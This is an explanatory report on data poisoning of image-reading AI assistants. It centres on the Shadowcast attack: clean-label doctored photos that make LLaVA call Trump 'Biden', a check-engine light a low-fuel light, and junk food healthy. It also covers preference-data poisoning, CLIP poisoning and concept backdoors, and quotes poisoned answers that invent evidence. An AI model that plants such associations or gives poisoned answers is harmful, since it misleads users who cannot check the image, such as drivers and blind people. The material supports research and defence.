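# Poisoned training data that makes image-reading AI assistants misname people or argue for false claims

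## How image-reading assistants are trained and where false examples can enter

A vision-language model (VLM) takes an image and text as input and answers in free text. People use VLMs as assistants, for example by photographing a meal, a dashboard warning light or a face in the news and asking what they are looking at. In a data poisoning attack, an attacker adds examples to the training data that change how the trained model answers. If a system only sorts images into fixed categories, poisoning can do no more than make it choose the wrong one. Because a VLM writes sentences, an attacker can also try to make it argue fluently for something false.

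When a user uploads an ordinary news photograph of Donald Trump and asks "Who is this person?", a model with clean training data gives his name. In *Shadowcast*, Xu, Yao and colleagues (2024) trained copies of LLaVA-1.5, an openly available VLM, on data that included a few dozen doctored examples, and those copies answered that he was Joe Biden. The error came from the training data, since the photograph itself was unaltered. Understanding how the training data caused it requires knowing roughly how the model gets from a photo to a reply.

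### From picture to words

The introductory book *From Pixels to Prompts* (Vo, 2026) divides a VLM into a vision encoder, a language model and a connector that joins them.

The vision encoder turns an image into a sequence of vectors, or lists of numbers, called the image's features. A common design cuts the image into small squares, for instance 16 by 16 pixels, and converts each square into a vector. It then updates each vector using all the others, so the vector for a patch of hair also contains information about the face below it.

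The connector converts those features into a form that the language model can take in. In LLaVA, the predecessor of the model above, the connector is a single grid of numbers, a matrix W (Liu, Li and colleagues, 2023, *Visual Instruction Tuning*). Multiplying each feature vector by W gives a vector of the same length as those that the language model uses for words. The language model then receives the vectors from the picture and the user's question as one sequence and writes the answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a probability for every possible next token.

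So the language model receives only the features, not the pixels, and it could not tell apart two pictures with identical features.

Exact matches are rare, but near matches are what the encoder is for. One can treat a picture's features as a point in a space with a great many dimensions, and measure how far apart two pictures are by the ordinary straight-line distance between their points:

‖F(a) − F(b)‖₂

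Here F is the encoder and a and b are the pictures. Training arranges these points so that the distance between them roughly reflects how different their meanings are. *EmbeddingGemma 2* (Schechter Vera, Dua and colleagues, 2026), a Google report on a model that turns text, images and sound into vectors, describes the goal as placing similar items near each other. Two photographs of Trump at different rallies should land close together even though almost every pixel differs, while a photograph of Trump should land far from one of a hamburger.

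The encoder learns the correspondence between images and features imperfectly. Changes to the pixels that are too faint for a person to notice can greatly change an image's features. An attacker can therefore make a photograph that anyone would recognize as Biden but whose features resemble those of Trump photographs. Shadowcast depends on this difference between what a person sees and what the encoder passes on.

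### Two rounds of fine-tuning

Developers usually build a VLM by connecting a vision encoder and a language model that already work separately, then training the combination on examples of the behaviour they want.

Visual instruction tuning is fine-tuning on images paired with questions or instructions and good answers. One of Liu and colleagues' examples shows people packing luggage around a car in an underground garage. The question is "What type of vehicle is featured in the image?" and the answer is a black sport utility vehicle. Training slightly changes the model's weights (its adjustable numbers) so that the words of this answer become more probable, given this image and this question. After Liu and colleagues trained their model on 158,000 examples, it could answer questions about pictures that were not in the training set.

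Two details of how Liu and colleagues trained their assistant matter for poisoning. First, a text-only version of GPT-4 wrote the questions and answers from captions and lists of object positions, without access to the pictures. The only human annotation was a few handmade examples for it to imitate. When examples are generated this way, a person may not check each one. Second, the team kept the vision encoder frozen, meaning that they never changed its weights. They first trained only the connector, on 595,000 captioned images, and then trained the connector and the language model together.

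A frozen encoder helps the attacker because a doctored photo of Biden whose features resemble those of Trump photos before training will keep those features afterwards. Fine-tuning on that photo with a text about Biden teaches the language model to produce "Joe Biden" for that region of feature space, which also contains genuine photos of Trump. If training also changes the encoder, the doctored photo and the genuine ones may drift apart, and the model may no longer misname Trump.

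Sources differ on how common it is to freeze the image encoder. Xu and colleagues call freezing typical of visual instruction tuning, and Ye, Rong and colleagues (2025), in *A Survey of Safety on Large Vision-Language Models*, describe it as current practice and a weakness. Developers of strong models have been moving toward training the encoder. *Cambrian-1* (2024), which compared many vision encoders inside the same kind of assistant, found that practice was mixed and that unfreezing was widely beneficial. *Open-Qwen2VL* (2025) reports that most state-of-the-art models now train the encoder during fine-tuning. When the project tested this, the average score improved but one benchmark dropped markedly. It kept its encoder frozen during the earlier pretraining stage because it lacked computing power. The Qwen Team at Alibaba, in the *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025), trained only the connector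 at first and then unfroze everything. Schechter Vera and colleagues, summing up earlier comparisons, call the evidence mixed.

The image encoder is usually frozen when LLaVA models are trained, but this is doubtful for the strongest recent models. Xu and colleagues ran their main experiments on LLaVA models, so in this respect their set-up probably favoured the attacker. The set-up is still realistic, since a small team adapting a released model to its own pictures also has reason to freeze the encoder to save computing power.

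Many developers add a second round, preference training, in which every example contains two answers and a mark showing which is better. In an example from *DPOison-VL* (Jian and Yang, 2026), a photo of Joe Biden appears with the question "Who is this person?", and "Biden" is the chosen answer and "Trump" the rejected one. Developers use this training to reduce invented details and make answers more helpful and safer.

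The common method is direct preference optimization (DPO). It keeps an unchanged copy of the starting model as a reference and asks, for each answer, how much more probable the answer has become than it was under the reference. The quantity of interest is the difference between the two:

m = log [π(y⁺) / π_ref(y⁺)] − log [π(y⁻) / π_ref(y⁻)]

In this formula, π(y⁺) and π(y⁻) are the probabilities that the model in training gives to the chosen and rejected answers, given the image and the question, and π_ref denotes the same probabilities under the reference copy. Training minimises −log σ(βm), where σ maps any number to between 0 and 1 and β sets the scale. The model and its reference start out identical, so m starts at zero, and the loss falls as the chosen answer becomes more probable relative to the rejected one. Instruction tuning only raises the probability of a good answer, whereas DPO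 widens the gap between a good answer and a bad one, and the bad one may be exactly what an attacker wants the model to say about a different image.

### Poison samples

Both rounds need more examples than most teams can write by hand, so teams gather them from elsewhere. The Qwen Team assembled about 1.2 million samples for its first round of fine-tuning, two thirds of them with images or video. It selected some from open datasets and web resources and generated others. Jian and Yang point out that developers also collect preference data from several sources, and that any sample from an outside contributor could be poisoned.

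A poison sample is a training example that an attacker made in order to change the model's later behaviour. In a dirty-label poison, the text does not match the picture, such as a photo of Trump with the caption "Joe Biden". It teaches the falsehood directly, and anyone who looks at it can see the error. In a clean-label poison, the text correctly describes what a person sees in the image. Under the definition in *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025), a human labeller must judge the label of every modified example correct. Shadowcast, for example, pairs a photo that a person recognises as Biden with a text about Biden. The false association comes from faint changes to the pixels that give the photo Trump-like features. Applied to preference data, the clean-label rule requires that the answer marked better really is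 the better one for the picture as a person sees it. Swapping the marks would make the sample a dirty-label poison.

Clean labels take more effort, but Xu and colleagues explain that they help an attacker avoid detection. Teams choose fine-tuning data far more carefully than the raw web material used in pretraining, so they may well notice a mislabelled face. The Qwen Team, for example, ran its samples through automatic rules and then through models that graded each answer, with special weight on whether it had read the picture correctly.

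Such a scoring model may be harder to fool than a person because it also processes the picture through a vision encoder. If that encoder resembles the one the attacker targeted, the model would in effect receive a picture of Trump with a text about Biden, and could reject the pair as a mismatch. This is a guess about one kind of filter. Xu and colleagues did not test any defences, which they list as a limitation.

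The original concept is what the user's picture shows, and the destination concept is what the attacker wants the model to say instead. In the running example, these are Donald Trump and Joe Biden, respectively. In Xu and colleagues' other cases, the model describes a check-engine light as a low-fuel light, junk food as healthy food, and children playing video games as an activity that is good for physical health. A destination concept can therefore be a name or a whole claim. Jian and Yang call pictures of the original concept "target" images and pictures of the destination concept "base" images. The attacker wants the model to keep identifying photos of Biden correctly, because a model that misnamed everyone would soon be noticed.

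The doctored images in Shadowcast start out as pictures of the destination concept, which is what the attacker wants the model to describe in place of the real subject. The texts paired with them describe that concept too. If the real subject is Trump, the attacker needs photos of him to know which features to imitate, but does not have to put any of them into the training data. A search of the data for false statements about Trump would therefore find none.

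Researchers report the size of an attack as a poison count, which is the number of poison samples, or as a poison rate, which is that number as a share of the clean training set. Adding 50 poison samples to a clean set of 3,500 gives a poison rate of 1.4%.

### What the attacker can do, and what the attacker knows

Xu and colleagues assume an attacker who can add a certain number of image-and-text pairs to the training set and can collect pictures of both concepts from the web or existing datasets. The attacker cannot control the training or the model afterwards, and every added pair has to look harmless. Jian and Yang set nearly the same limits for preference data and specify that the attacker cannot alter the developer's existing examples or the picture a user later uploads.

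The experiments differ in how much the attacker knows about the target model. Ye and colleagues define white-box access as full knowledge of a model, including its weights, and black-box access as only the ability to put inputs in and read outputs. Grey-box access lies in between. Xu and colleagues' grey-box attacker knows only the vision encoder. That is enough, because the attack only requires placing a picture at a chosen point in the encoder's feature space, which the attacker can do without knowing the connector or the language model.

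For open models, it is fairly modest to assume that an attacker has the assistant's image encoder, because developers reuse public ones. Liu and colleagues took theirs from CLIP, a public model that matches images with text. The Qwen Team started from published SigLIP-2 weights but trained them further, so an attacker with only the published version would have a slightly different encoder from the assistant's. The assumption is harder to defend for closed commercial assistants, as Xu and colleagues concede.

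An attacker who knows nothing about the target model has to make the poison samples with a different model. In their black-box tests, Xu and colleagues made samples with one of two open VLMs, InstructBLIP or MiniGPT-v2, then used them to train LLaVA-1.5, which has a different encoder, connector and language model. The attack was weaker but still mostly worked. They say this is probably because images altered to mislead one vision model often mislead others, as earlier research had found. Ye and colleagues' definition of a black-box attacker also allows querying the target, which this method doesn't involve.

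Jian and Yang make the strongest assumption, that the attacker has white-box access to the model the developer starts from. In their scenario that model is public, so the attacker can download it too.

Several better-known attacks on VLMs overlap with this kind of poisoning but have different aims. A backdoor produces the planted answer only when the input contains a trigger, such as an odd word in the question or a mark on the picture, while this poisoning works with an unaltered photo and an everyday question. Attacks made while the model is in use alter the input picture and leave the model unchanged, so each one affects only the conversations in which somebody supplies such a picture. Jailbreaks aim to get past a model's safety behaviour so that it follows harmful instructions. Xu and colleagues note that jailbreaks do not affect the great majority of users, who never give such instructions.

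## Making an assistant name the wrong person or thing

Entity misidentification is an implanted tendency to name one particular person or thing as another. Xu and colleagues call it a Label Attack, because the destination concept is just a label such as "Joe Biden". Assistants often misname things, so the term applies only when an attacker chose both the entity and the wrong name. The assistant must also make the same error across many unaltered pictures of that entity, including ones that were not in the training data. The error must run in only one direction, so that the assistant still names Biden himself correctly.

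Models often misname people even when no one has poisoned their training data. *Benchmarking Large and Small MLLMs* (2025) reports that LLaVA-NeXT, a later model in the LLaVA family, correctly named Western celebrities in five of nine cases and failed on Asian ones. In *VLMs Need Words*, Shahgir, Chen and colleagues (2026) found that newer models recognised East Asian male celebrities more consistently than celebrities from other groups, such as African men, and that one model family, InternVL3.5, failed to recognise most celebrities. These gaps probably arise because some faces appeared more often in training than others. This doesn't push a model toward one particular wrong name, so a model that has not learned a face can give a different name for each photo.

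A model might always mistake one actor for another who looks like him by accident, and nobody could tell from the answers alone whether an attacker was responsible. To find out, researchers can train a second copy without the suspect examples and ask it the same questions. Xu and colleagues had such a copy, and it named Trump correctly.

Misidentifying someone is different from inventing a detail, where the assistant describes something that isn't in the picture, often because the question suggested it. In the same 2025 benchmark, GPT-4V described pictures accurately in 14 of 15 cases with misleading questions or instructions, and LLaVA-NeXT did so in 8 of 15. An answer that misidentifies someone can be accurate in every other respect. For example, the poisoned model that identifies Trump as Biden also correctly mentions his suit and tie.

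A symmetric swap would make the model call Trump "Biden" and Biden "Trump", and anyone who tried it on a few photos of Biden would notice. A one-way attack makes the model call both men "Biden", so a tester who uses only photos of Biden finds nothing wrong.

### How a true caption about Biden renames Trump

Xu and colleagues used about 200 photos each of Trump and Biden to make the poison samples, and kept another 200 of Trump for testing. Every poison sample starts as a photo of Biden.

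They wrote the text in two steps. LLaVA-1.5 first described the Biden photo in detail. GPT-3.5-turbo, a language model, then paraphrased that description under an instruction to mention Joe Biden. The description keeps the text faithful to the picture, so a person who checks the pair finds that they match. The paraphrase adds the name, because the description alone might be "a man in a suit speaks at a podium", which would teach the model nothing about names.

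One resulting text describes Biden in a suit and tie giving a speech from a podium. Another, for a picture of him in a military uniform holding a sword, compares his looks to Napoleon's. A clean label only has to match what a person sees in the picture, and this text does. The name is correct only because Xu and colleagues had sorted the photos by hand. The paraphrasing model received only the description and the instruction, so it would have written "Joe Biden" into a caption for a photo of anybody.

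The picture comes next. Xu and colleagues state the aim as an optimisation problem:

minimise ‖F(x_p) − F(x_o)‖₂ over x_p, subject to ‖x_p − x_d‖_∞ ≤ ε

F is the vision encoder. The original-concept image x_o is a photo of Trump, the destination-concept image x_d is a photo of Biden, and x_p is the doctored picture the attacker wants to find. The first expression is the distance between the features of the doctored picture and the Trump photo, which the attacker minimizes. The second is the largest change to any pixel value between the doctored picture and the Biden photo, which the attacker must keep below a small limit ε. Xu and colleagues paired the Trump and Biden photos at random.

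The limit keeps the doctored picture looking like Biden to a human viewer. Without it, the solution for x_p would simply be the Trump photo, and the sample would be a dirty-label poison.

Such small changes can shift a picture's features a long way because there are so many of them. A photo of 300 by 300 pixels has 270,000 adjustable values, since each pixel has a red, a green and a blue one. The attacker can choose all the changes so that they push the features in the same direction, and their effects add up.

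Ordinary fine-tuning then raises the probability of the text about Biden given the features F(x_p). Because F(x_p) lies close to F(x_o), the same change in the weights also makes that text more likely for the real Trump photo.

The error also extends to new photos of Trump. Each poison sample imitates a Trump photo, so together the samples mark many points in the region where the encoder places pictures of him. A new photo of Trump falls among those points. With 50 poison samples, the assistant named Biden for over 95% of the held-out Trump photos.

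This construction also explains why the error runs one way. All the poison texts are about Biden, so no example teaches the model to say "Trump" for anything. Genuine photos of Biden lie in a different region of the feature space, where the model already gave the right answer. Xu and colleagues' evidence on this point is indirect. Their poisoned models scored about the same as the clean model on GQA and VizWiz, two general benchmarks of questions about pictures, but those scores would hardly change if a model stopped recognizing one politician. Jian and Yang test directly whether the model still recognizes Biden, using photos of him that they kept out of training.

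Xu and colleagues print answers from a clean model and from a copy trained with 100 poison samples. For one photo of Trump, the clean copy answered, "This person is Donald Trump, the 45th President of the United States." The poisoned copy called him "the current U.S. president Joe Biden", dressed in a suit and tie. For a second photo of Trump, the clean copy worded its answer differently, while the poisoned copy repeated its sentence word for word.

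The poison texts also include the phrase "current U.S. president Joe Biden", so the model evidently learned more than a name from them. The description was true when Xu and colleagues wrote their paper but has been false since January 2025. A model poisoned this way at the time would now be wrong about who is president as well as who is in the image.

The attack can work even when the user's question resembles nothing in the poisoned data. Xu and colleagues tried three wordings for each task, none of which they had used in fine-tuning, and the attack worked across them. The mechanism predicts this, because the false association attaches to the picture's features and depends little on the user's wording.

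### A warning light with the wrong meaning

The method applies to objects as well as faces. In Xu and colleagues' other naming task, the original concept is a car's check-engine light and the destination concept is a low-fuel light. The poison samples are correctly captioned pictures of low-fuel lights whose features are close to those of check-engine lights.

When asked "What does this warning light mean?", the clean model identified a check-engine light and said it usually signals a problem with the engine or emission control system. The poisoned model answered that the light "indicates that the vehicle's fuel level is low, and it needs refueling soon".

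In one of the printed examples, the clean model describes the light as an orange sign with the word "CHECK" on it. The poisoned model also correctly calls the light orange but misidentifies it as a low-fuel light, even though the word "CHECK" is legible in the photo and contradicts that answer.

Misnaming a warning light can lead directly to a wrong action. Someone who uploads a photo of Trump usually has a fair idea of who he is and can dismiss a wrong name, but someone who asks about a warning light doesn't know what it means. If the assistant calls an engine light a fuel light, a driver who believes it will buy petrol and keep driving with an engine fault. A driver who had just filled the tank would notice the mistake, but one with a quarter of a tank left would not.

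The attack was somewhat weaker on dashboard lights, succeeding over 80% of the time with 50 poison samples. But it also threatens assistants that decline to name faces, since that policy doesn't cover dashboard lights.

### Earlier attacks with mismatched captions

Researchers planted false associations between pictures and words in CLIP before anyone tried it on assistants. CLIP is a model that matches images with text, and LLaVA uses its encoder. Training moves each image's vector closer to the vector of its own caption and further from the vectors of other captions. The training pairs come from the web, mostly without human review.

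In *Poisoning and Backdooring Contrastive Learning*, Carlini and Terzis (2021) picked a random picture and a wrong label for it, such as "basketball". They added the picture to the training data several times, each time with a different caption that fit the wrong label. Three of these picture-caption pairs among three million were enough to make the trained model choose that label from 1,000 options in 40% of their trials.

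The captions were varied because, if every copy of the picture had the same one, training could match the two by moving only the caption's vector. Moving the vectors of many different captions is harder, so training tends to move the picture's vector instead.

One attack by Carlini and Terzis targets a single picture. They tested whether the model misclassified the exact image they had put into its training data, which it can do by memorising that image. They also built a backdoor version that works on any picture, but only after someone pastes a small checkerboard patch on it. Neither version makes a model misidentify a person in every ordinary photo of them.

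Yang, He and colleagues (2022) came closer in *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Multimodal Encoders*. They attacked image search, where a user types a description and CLIP returns the pictures whose vectors lie nearest to it. They paired captions about sheep with pictures of aeroplanes, using 125 false pairs, or 0.08% of the data. When they then searched with sheep captions that the model had not seen in training, an aeroplane appeared among the first five results 86% of the time, compared with 9% for randomly chosen captions. So the false association held for a whole class of things, including new examples.

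Despite the 86% figure, an aeroplane came first in only 28% of the searches. On a second dataset, where the aim was to return dogs for captions about boats, a dog appeared in the top ten about half the time. A user who searches for sheep and finds an aeroplane among the results will also see that something has gone wrong, but an assistant gives one answer, and the user may have nothing to compare it with.

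Both teams used plainly false captions. Xu and colleagues also planted an association, but they used true captions and altered the pictures instead. They took the image objective from clean-label attacks on image classifiers. The encoders learn the wrong association in the CLIP attacks, whereas the language model learns it in Shadowcast.

Research on poisoning CLIP has also continued. *ToxicTextCLIP* (2025) focuses on poisoning the captions and reports higher success when the attacker poisons images too. *Pre-training CLIP against Data Poisoning with Optimal Transport-based Matching and Alignment* (2025) proposes a defence and still defines targeted poisoning as making the model misjudge a particular picture.

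### Cases that strain the definition

The Trump-to-Biden task looks clear because the test photos show Trump, usually alone, and the question is who he is. Other photos are harder to judge. The cases below are inferred from how the attack works, not from experimental results.

If the photo shows Trump and Biden shaking hands and the user asks who is in it, "Joe Biden" is part of the right answer. The attack has succeeded only if the answer attaches Biden's name to Trump, for example by calling both men Biden or by putting Biden on the wrong side of the picture. Xu and colleagues' scoring rule would count an answer with both names as a failed attack, even if it swapped them. A tester would need to ask about one man at a time ("Who is the man on the left?"). It is unclear what a poisoned model would answer, because the doctored pictures imitate photos of Trump as a whole, and the features of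 a mixed photo only partly resemble those.

If a photo shows a stranger who looks like Trump, a clean model may well call him Trump, which is ordinary misrecognition. A poisoned model may call him Biden, whom he doesn't resemble. This isn't strictly entity misidentification, since the man isn't the entity the attacker chose, but the poisoning still caused the answer. The poisoning affects images that the encoder maps to a particular region of feature space, and a stranger's photo can land there too.

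Impersonators are harder still, because more than one answer is right. If a comedian in a wig and a red tie plays Trump on television, a good assistant might name the comedian or say that he is playing Trump. Answering just "Donald Trump" is an understandable mistake, but "Joe Biden" is wrong on any interpretation. It seems better to restrict the term to genuine pictures of the entity and to count errors on lookalikes and impersonators separately, as spillover. Counting the impersonator as a picture of Trump because the clean model would have answered "Trump" would make the clean model's own mistakes part of the definition.

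In the last case, the answer gives the wrong name but the right biography, such as "Joe Biden, the 45th president, who owns a golf resort in Florida". This meets the definition, which concerns only the name, but it is a much weaker deception because an attentive reader can see that the facts belong to somebody else. How often a poisoned model would answer like this depends on whether the attack changes only the name or changes which person the model describes.

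Shahgir and colleagues provide some evidence for the second possibility. They gave models two images and asked which of four faces in the second matched a marked face in the first. The smallest Qwen3-VL model was right 77% of the time when the faces belonged to celebrities it could name, and 41% of the time when the faces were invented. The largest of the three sizes they tested was right 84% and 66% of the time. They conclude that a model that can name something tends to rely on the name and neglect the visual detail.

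If that is right, then once a model has learned "Biden" as the name for Trump's face, the rest of its answer should be about Biden. The evidence for faces is not very strong, though. The models' internal features also separated the celebrities better than the invented faces, so some of the gap arose before the models put anything into words. Asking the models to reason step by step in words helped a lot with simple shapes but did not generally help with faces.

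In the answers that Xu and colleagues print, the poisoned model gives Trump both Biden's name and Biden's office, which is consistent with it replacing the whole person. But the poison texts also contained that office, so the model may have repeated them. A better test would be a question that depends on identity without asking for a name. If a user uploaded a photo of Trump and asked which party the man belongs to, "Democratic" would mean that the model had replaced the whole person, and "Republican" that it had replaced only the name.

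### Teaching a model the names of private people

The same training process can teach a model the correct name for a new face. Miao, Jia and colleagues (2026) treat this as a privacy threat in *DP²-VL*. In their scenario, someone collects a person's photos from social media, captions them with the person's name and relationships, fine-tunes a VLM on them and puts the model online. Anyone can then upload another photo of the person to learn who they are.

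To measure the risk, Miao and colleagues built a dataset with seven kinds of scene: single people, people with belongings such as pets and vehicles, classmates, colleagues, couples, families and friends. Each kind covers ten people, with about 25 images per person split between training and testing. The training images included both original photos and synthetic images.

After fine-tuning on the single-person scenes, LLaVA-1.5 identified the person shown, a private individual, in 94% of test cases when the prompt only asked for a description of the image, and in 95% when the prompt asked directly about identity.

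Miao and colleagues then used poisoning as protection. Before a person shares a photo, the method slightly alters its pixels to move its feature vector towards the same vector with every sign reversed. A model trained on such photos links the person's name to a region of feature space that contains none of their unaltered photos. When a user later uploads an ordinary photo of the person, its features fall outside that region, so the model does not give the name.

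Shadowcast moves a picture's features towards those of another chosen person. Miao and colleagues move them away from those of the person pictured, without choosing anyone else, so the model fails to learn the person's name but does not learn a particular wrong one. Their method exploits the same weakness in the encoder, though it isn't entity misidentification.

The protection works well only when all the training photos are altered. When Miao and colleagues altered all of them, the model identified the person in 2% of cases with the general prompts and 7% with the direct ones. When they altered 80%, the figures were 51% and 66%. This is a serious limit for people who have already posted pictures, since a few old unprotected photos can undo most of the benefit. Cleaning the images before training also weakens the protection. A method that uses an image-generating model to remove small alterations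 raised the rate with the general prompts from 2% to as much as 28%.

The experiment also requires knowledge of the model. Miao and colleagues measured the features after the connector, and they made a new set of protected photos each for Qwen-VL and MiniGPT-v2, but a person who posts a holiday picture does not know which model somebody will train on it.

Miao and colleagues found that when they blurred the images heavily, the fine-tuned model tended to return what it had memorised in training, whatever the picture showed. This can also make an assistant give a wrong name, but it doesn't meet the definition because the error is no longer about one entity.

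Miao and colleagues' work matters for misnaming mainly because it shows how little training an assistant needs to learn a new name. It also suggests that clean labels matter mostly for famous people. A reviewer can't tell whether the name under a stranger's photo is right, so a false caption there would be as hard to spot as a doctored picture. Miao and colleagues did not test false names, but fine-tuning works the same way whether or not the name is true.

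### Wrong names from an attacker who controls the training

Shen, Lyu and colleagues (2025), in *Concept-Guided Backdoor Attack on Vision Language Models*, report errors that look much like those in Shadowcast, with models misidentifying cats and giraffes as dogs. Whether these are the same kind of attack depends on what triggers the error and what the attacker has to control.

They present two attacks. In one, an ordinary object in the picture is the trigger. When a dog appears, for example, the model adds an irrelevant fixed phrase to its caption, such as "bad model with backdoor injection". The user's picture is unaltered, but the model still identifies the dog correctly.

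The other attack does produce wrong names, and its only trigger is the thing being misnamed. The attacker must run the training, whereas Xu and colleagues' attacker can only add examples. Shen and colleagues temporarily add a layer to the model whose units stand for simple visual features, such as "pointed ears" or "whisker length". They find the units that contribute most to the word "cat", train the model to suppress them, and then remove the layer. None of the training captions mention cats. Afterwards, the model often writes "dog" when given a photo of a cat.

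Shen and colleagues suppress the evidence for one word and let the model produce whatever it will instead, so they also don't choose the wrong name. In the captions, women sometimes became men or boys, zebras became dogs, and a vase became a bouquet of flowers. They therefore count the attack as successful when the clean model's caption contains the word "cat" and the attacked model's caption does not.

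That standard is loose, as the paper's own breakdown shows. On COCO, a large set of captioned photos, the attack had a success rate of 98.9%, or 174 captions. A language model used as a judge found that 126 of these replaced the cat with something else, 26 used a synonym such as "kitten", which is not an error, and 22 left the animal out. The true rate of misnaming is therefore closer to 70%, and the attackers did not control which wrong name appeared.

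They also tried a simpler attack, closer to ordinary poisoning, in which they replaced the word for the victim concept in the training captions with arbitrary other words. The right word then disappeared from 98% to 100% of the model's captions for men, dogs and beaches. Shen and colleagues describe the damage to normal performance as minimal, but for dogs a standard measure of caption quality fell from 109.5 to 83.9, which a developer would probably notice.

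Shen and colleagues list Shadowcast among the attacks that depend on altered pixels in the user's picture, and they report that such attacks collapse when a filter cleans the picture first. But Xu and colleagues' design for Shadowcast alters only the training images, so there is nothing in the user's photo to clean. The description does fit *CBV* (2026), another clean-label attack on VLMs, in which the model replaces "people" with "dog" when the input image contains the trigger and otherwise behaves normally.

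Shen and colleagues found the most useful result for the lookalike problem as a side effect of their attack on cats. They tested the attacked model on other things that were also missing from the attack's training data. Its failure rate did not rise for buses and balconies, but it rose from 20% to 80% for "mouse" and from 52% to 97% for "teddy". They attribute this to the association of mice and teddy bears with cats. An attack on one concept can thus damage related concepts, at least with this method. General benchmarks like GQA and VizWiz would not show whether a model that calls Trump Biden also calls Trump's sons Biden.

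## Making an assistant argue for a false claim about a picture

An assistant poisoned to produce persuasive misinformation gives reasons for a false claim about what a picture shows. In the standard example, a user uploads a photo of a hamburger and French fries and asks, "Is the food in the image healthy?" A model trained on clean data answers no, because both are high in calories and unhealthy fats. The poisoned model answers yes and gives reasons. Xu and colleagues call this a Persuasion Attack, in which the destination concept is a claim instead of a name.

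Persuasive misinformation differs from misnaming in that the model gives reasons for the false claim. A model that only answered "yes" would be wrong about hamburgers without arguing for anything. Xu and colleagues' success rate doesn't reflect this difference, because their scoring would count a bare "yes" as a success.

A VLM can argue for a false claim because it writes free text. It composes a new answer for each photo, can mention details that seem to come from that photo, and can respond when the user asks why. A classifier that put hamburgers in a "healthy" category could not give reasons for the choice, and CLIP could at most rank a false caption too highly.

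Fendley and colleagues describe this difference as one between concrete tasks and meta-tasks. In a concrete task, the attacker wants a predefined change in the output, such as a particular inserted word. In a meta-task, the output has to meet some condition, such as containing an insult, but the wording can vary. Misnaming Trump is close to a concrete task because the words "Joe Biden" have to appear. Persuasive misinformation is a meta-task because a model can present a hamburger as healthy in many ways.

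### Writing the texts

The doctored pictures work the same way as in the misnaming attack, with healthy meals in place of Biden and hamburgers with fries in place of Trump. The captions take more effort to write, because it is harder to include a claim than a name.

LLaVA-1.5 again wrote the first descriptions. Xu and colleagues point out that such a description of a nutritious meal might list the food without mentioning health. Training on it could teach the model to see vegetables in a picture of a hamburger, but would not directly teach it to call the hamburger healthy.

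GPT-3.5-turbo paraphrased each image description under instructions to mention "healthy food", explain why the food was healthy and, if appropriate, mention that it was rich in protein, essential amino acids, vitamins, fibre and minerals. One of the resulting texts describes a bowl of avocados, tomatoes and zucchini on a wooden table and calls them great sources of fibre, vitamins and essential amino acids, which overstates the amino acid content of tomatoes and zucchini. Another describes a platter of grapefruits, apples, limes and oranges with a bowl of almonds.

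In the video-game task, the poison samples start as photos of children doing physical activities. GPT-3.5-turbo had to mention "physical health", say that the activity was good for children's physical health and, if appropriate, mention that the children were focused and having a great time. One text describes children absorbed in a soccer game and calls it excellent for their physical health. Another also explains the handbags and chairs in the picture as places to keep belongings and rest.

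Fine-tuning raises the probability of the whole text, so when the model receives features like those of a hamburger photo, the claim, the list of ingredients, the nutritional vocabulary and the cheerful tone all become more likely. Some of the attacker's wording also reappears in the poisoned model's answers. Xu and colleagues told GPT-3.5-turbo to mention "vitamins, fiber and minerals", and their poisoned models praised hamburgers for "essential vitamins, fiber, and minerals".

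The poison samples don't seem to teach the model how to argue, though. The instruction for the food texts was to include an explanation, while the one for the activity texts was only to assert that the activity was healthy. Neither of the two activity texts that Xu and colleagues print explains what soccer does for a child's body. Yet their poisoned model defended video games by citing reflexes, motor skills and hand-eye coordination. Unless other poison texts contained these points, the model had learned them before it was poisoned. The poison texts are also descriptions rather than answers to questions, yet the model gave replies that begin with "Yes". An attacker may therefore need to plant only the claim, and a more capable model would probably defend it better.

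### The published answers, sentence by sentence

For each naming task, Xu and colleagues show two answers from the poisoned model next to the clean model's answers for the same photos.

In the first food answer, the poisoned model begins with the planted claim, "Yes, the food in the image is healthy." It then states that the food consists of fresh vegetables, including tomatoes, cucumbers and lettuce, which are rich in vitamins, fibre and minerals. The clean model described the same photo as a hamburger and French fries. A hamburger may well contain lettuce and tomato, so a user who checks could find them. The answer is deceptive because "consists of" implies that there is no bun, meat or fries. The model ends by saying that these nutrients contribute to health, which is true of vegetables but irrelevant to the fries.

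In the second food answer, the poisoned model goes further, listing broccoli and "a protein-rich meat, such as chicken or beef". It almost certainly made up the broccoli, which rarely comes with a hamburger and which the clean model did not mention. The meat is real, but the model presents it only as a source of protein. It then concludes that the ingredients make a balanced meal, which would be reasonable if the meal were as described.

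A sample answer in the instructions for Xu and colleagues' human raters suggests that the invented food comes from the poison text. The answer describes a picture of a hamburger but mentions apples, oranges, a bowl of nuts and a glass of water. According to the instructions, the picture contains tomatoes and cucumbers but no apples, oranges or glass of water. The fruit and nuts closely resemble the platter in the poison text above. A text about a healthy meal lists the foods in it, and the model seems to learn the list along with the claim. Learning such details did not hurt the attack in the Trump task, because a suit and a podium fit either man.

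The video-game answers are less alike. For one photo, the clean model described a girl as playing video games and warned about sitting in front of a screen. The poisoned model answered that the girl was enjoying a fun, interactive activity and that playing with "a toy, such as a toy car" develops motor skills, hand-eye coordination and balance. The clean model's answer suggests that there was no toy car. The poisoned model ended with the true claim that physical activities improve cardiovascular health, strength and flexibility, but it gave no reason to think that the girl was doing anything physical.

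For the other photo, the poisoned model described the activity correctly. It said that playing video games can be good for physical health and helps hand-eye coordination, reflexes and motor skills, which is at least arguable. It then called gaming a fun way to exercise for children who don't like traditional sports, which is false for anyone who plays sitting down. The answer ended with sensible advice about balancing screen time with "other physical activities". The clean model gave nearly the same advice without the word "other", so only the poisoned model's wording implies that gaming is a physical activity.

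The poisoned models' answers mislead in two ways. Some invent visual evidence, like the broccoli and the toy car, while others describe the picture fairly but draw a false conclusion from it. These two types don't correspond to the two tasks, since one of the video-game answers contains an invented toy.

A user can catch invented evidence by looking at the photo, without knowing anything about nutrition. Someone who photographed their own lunch already knows that it contained no broccoli. Blind users can't check this way, and they are among the people who most need such assistants. Xu and colleagues used two benchmarks to show that their poisoned models still worked normally, and one of the benchmarks, VizWiz, consists of questions that blind people asked about pictures.

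Users can't catch a false conclusion just by checking the picture. The photo shows a child playing a video game, but it doesn't show whether gaming counts as exercise. Users need outside knowledge to judge that, and someone who had it might not have asked. Selective description, as in the answer about lettuce and tomato, is nearly as hard to catch, because everything the model names may be in the picture.

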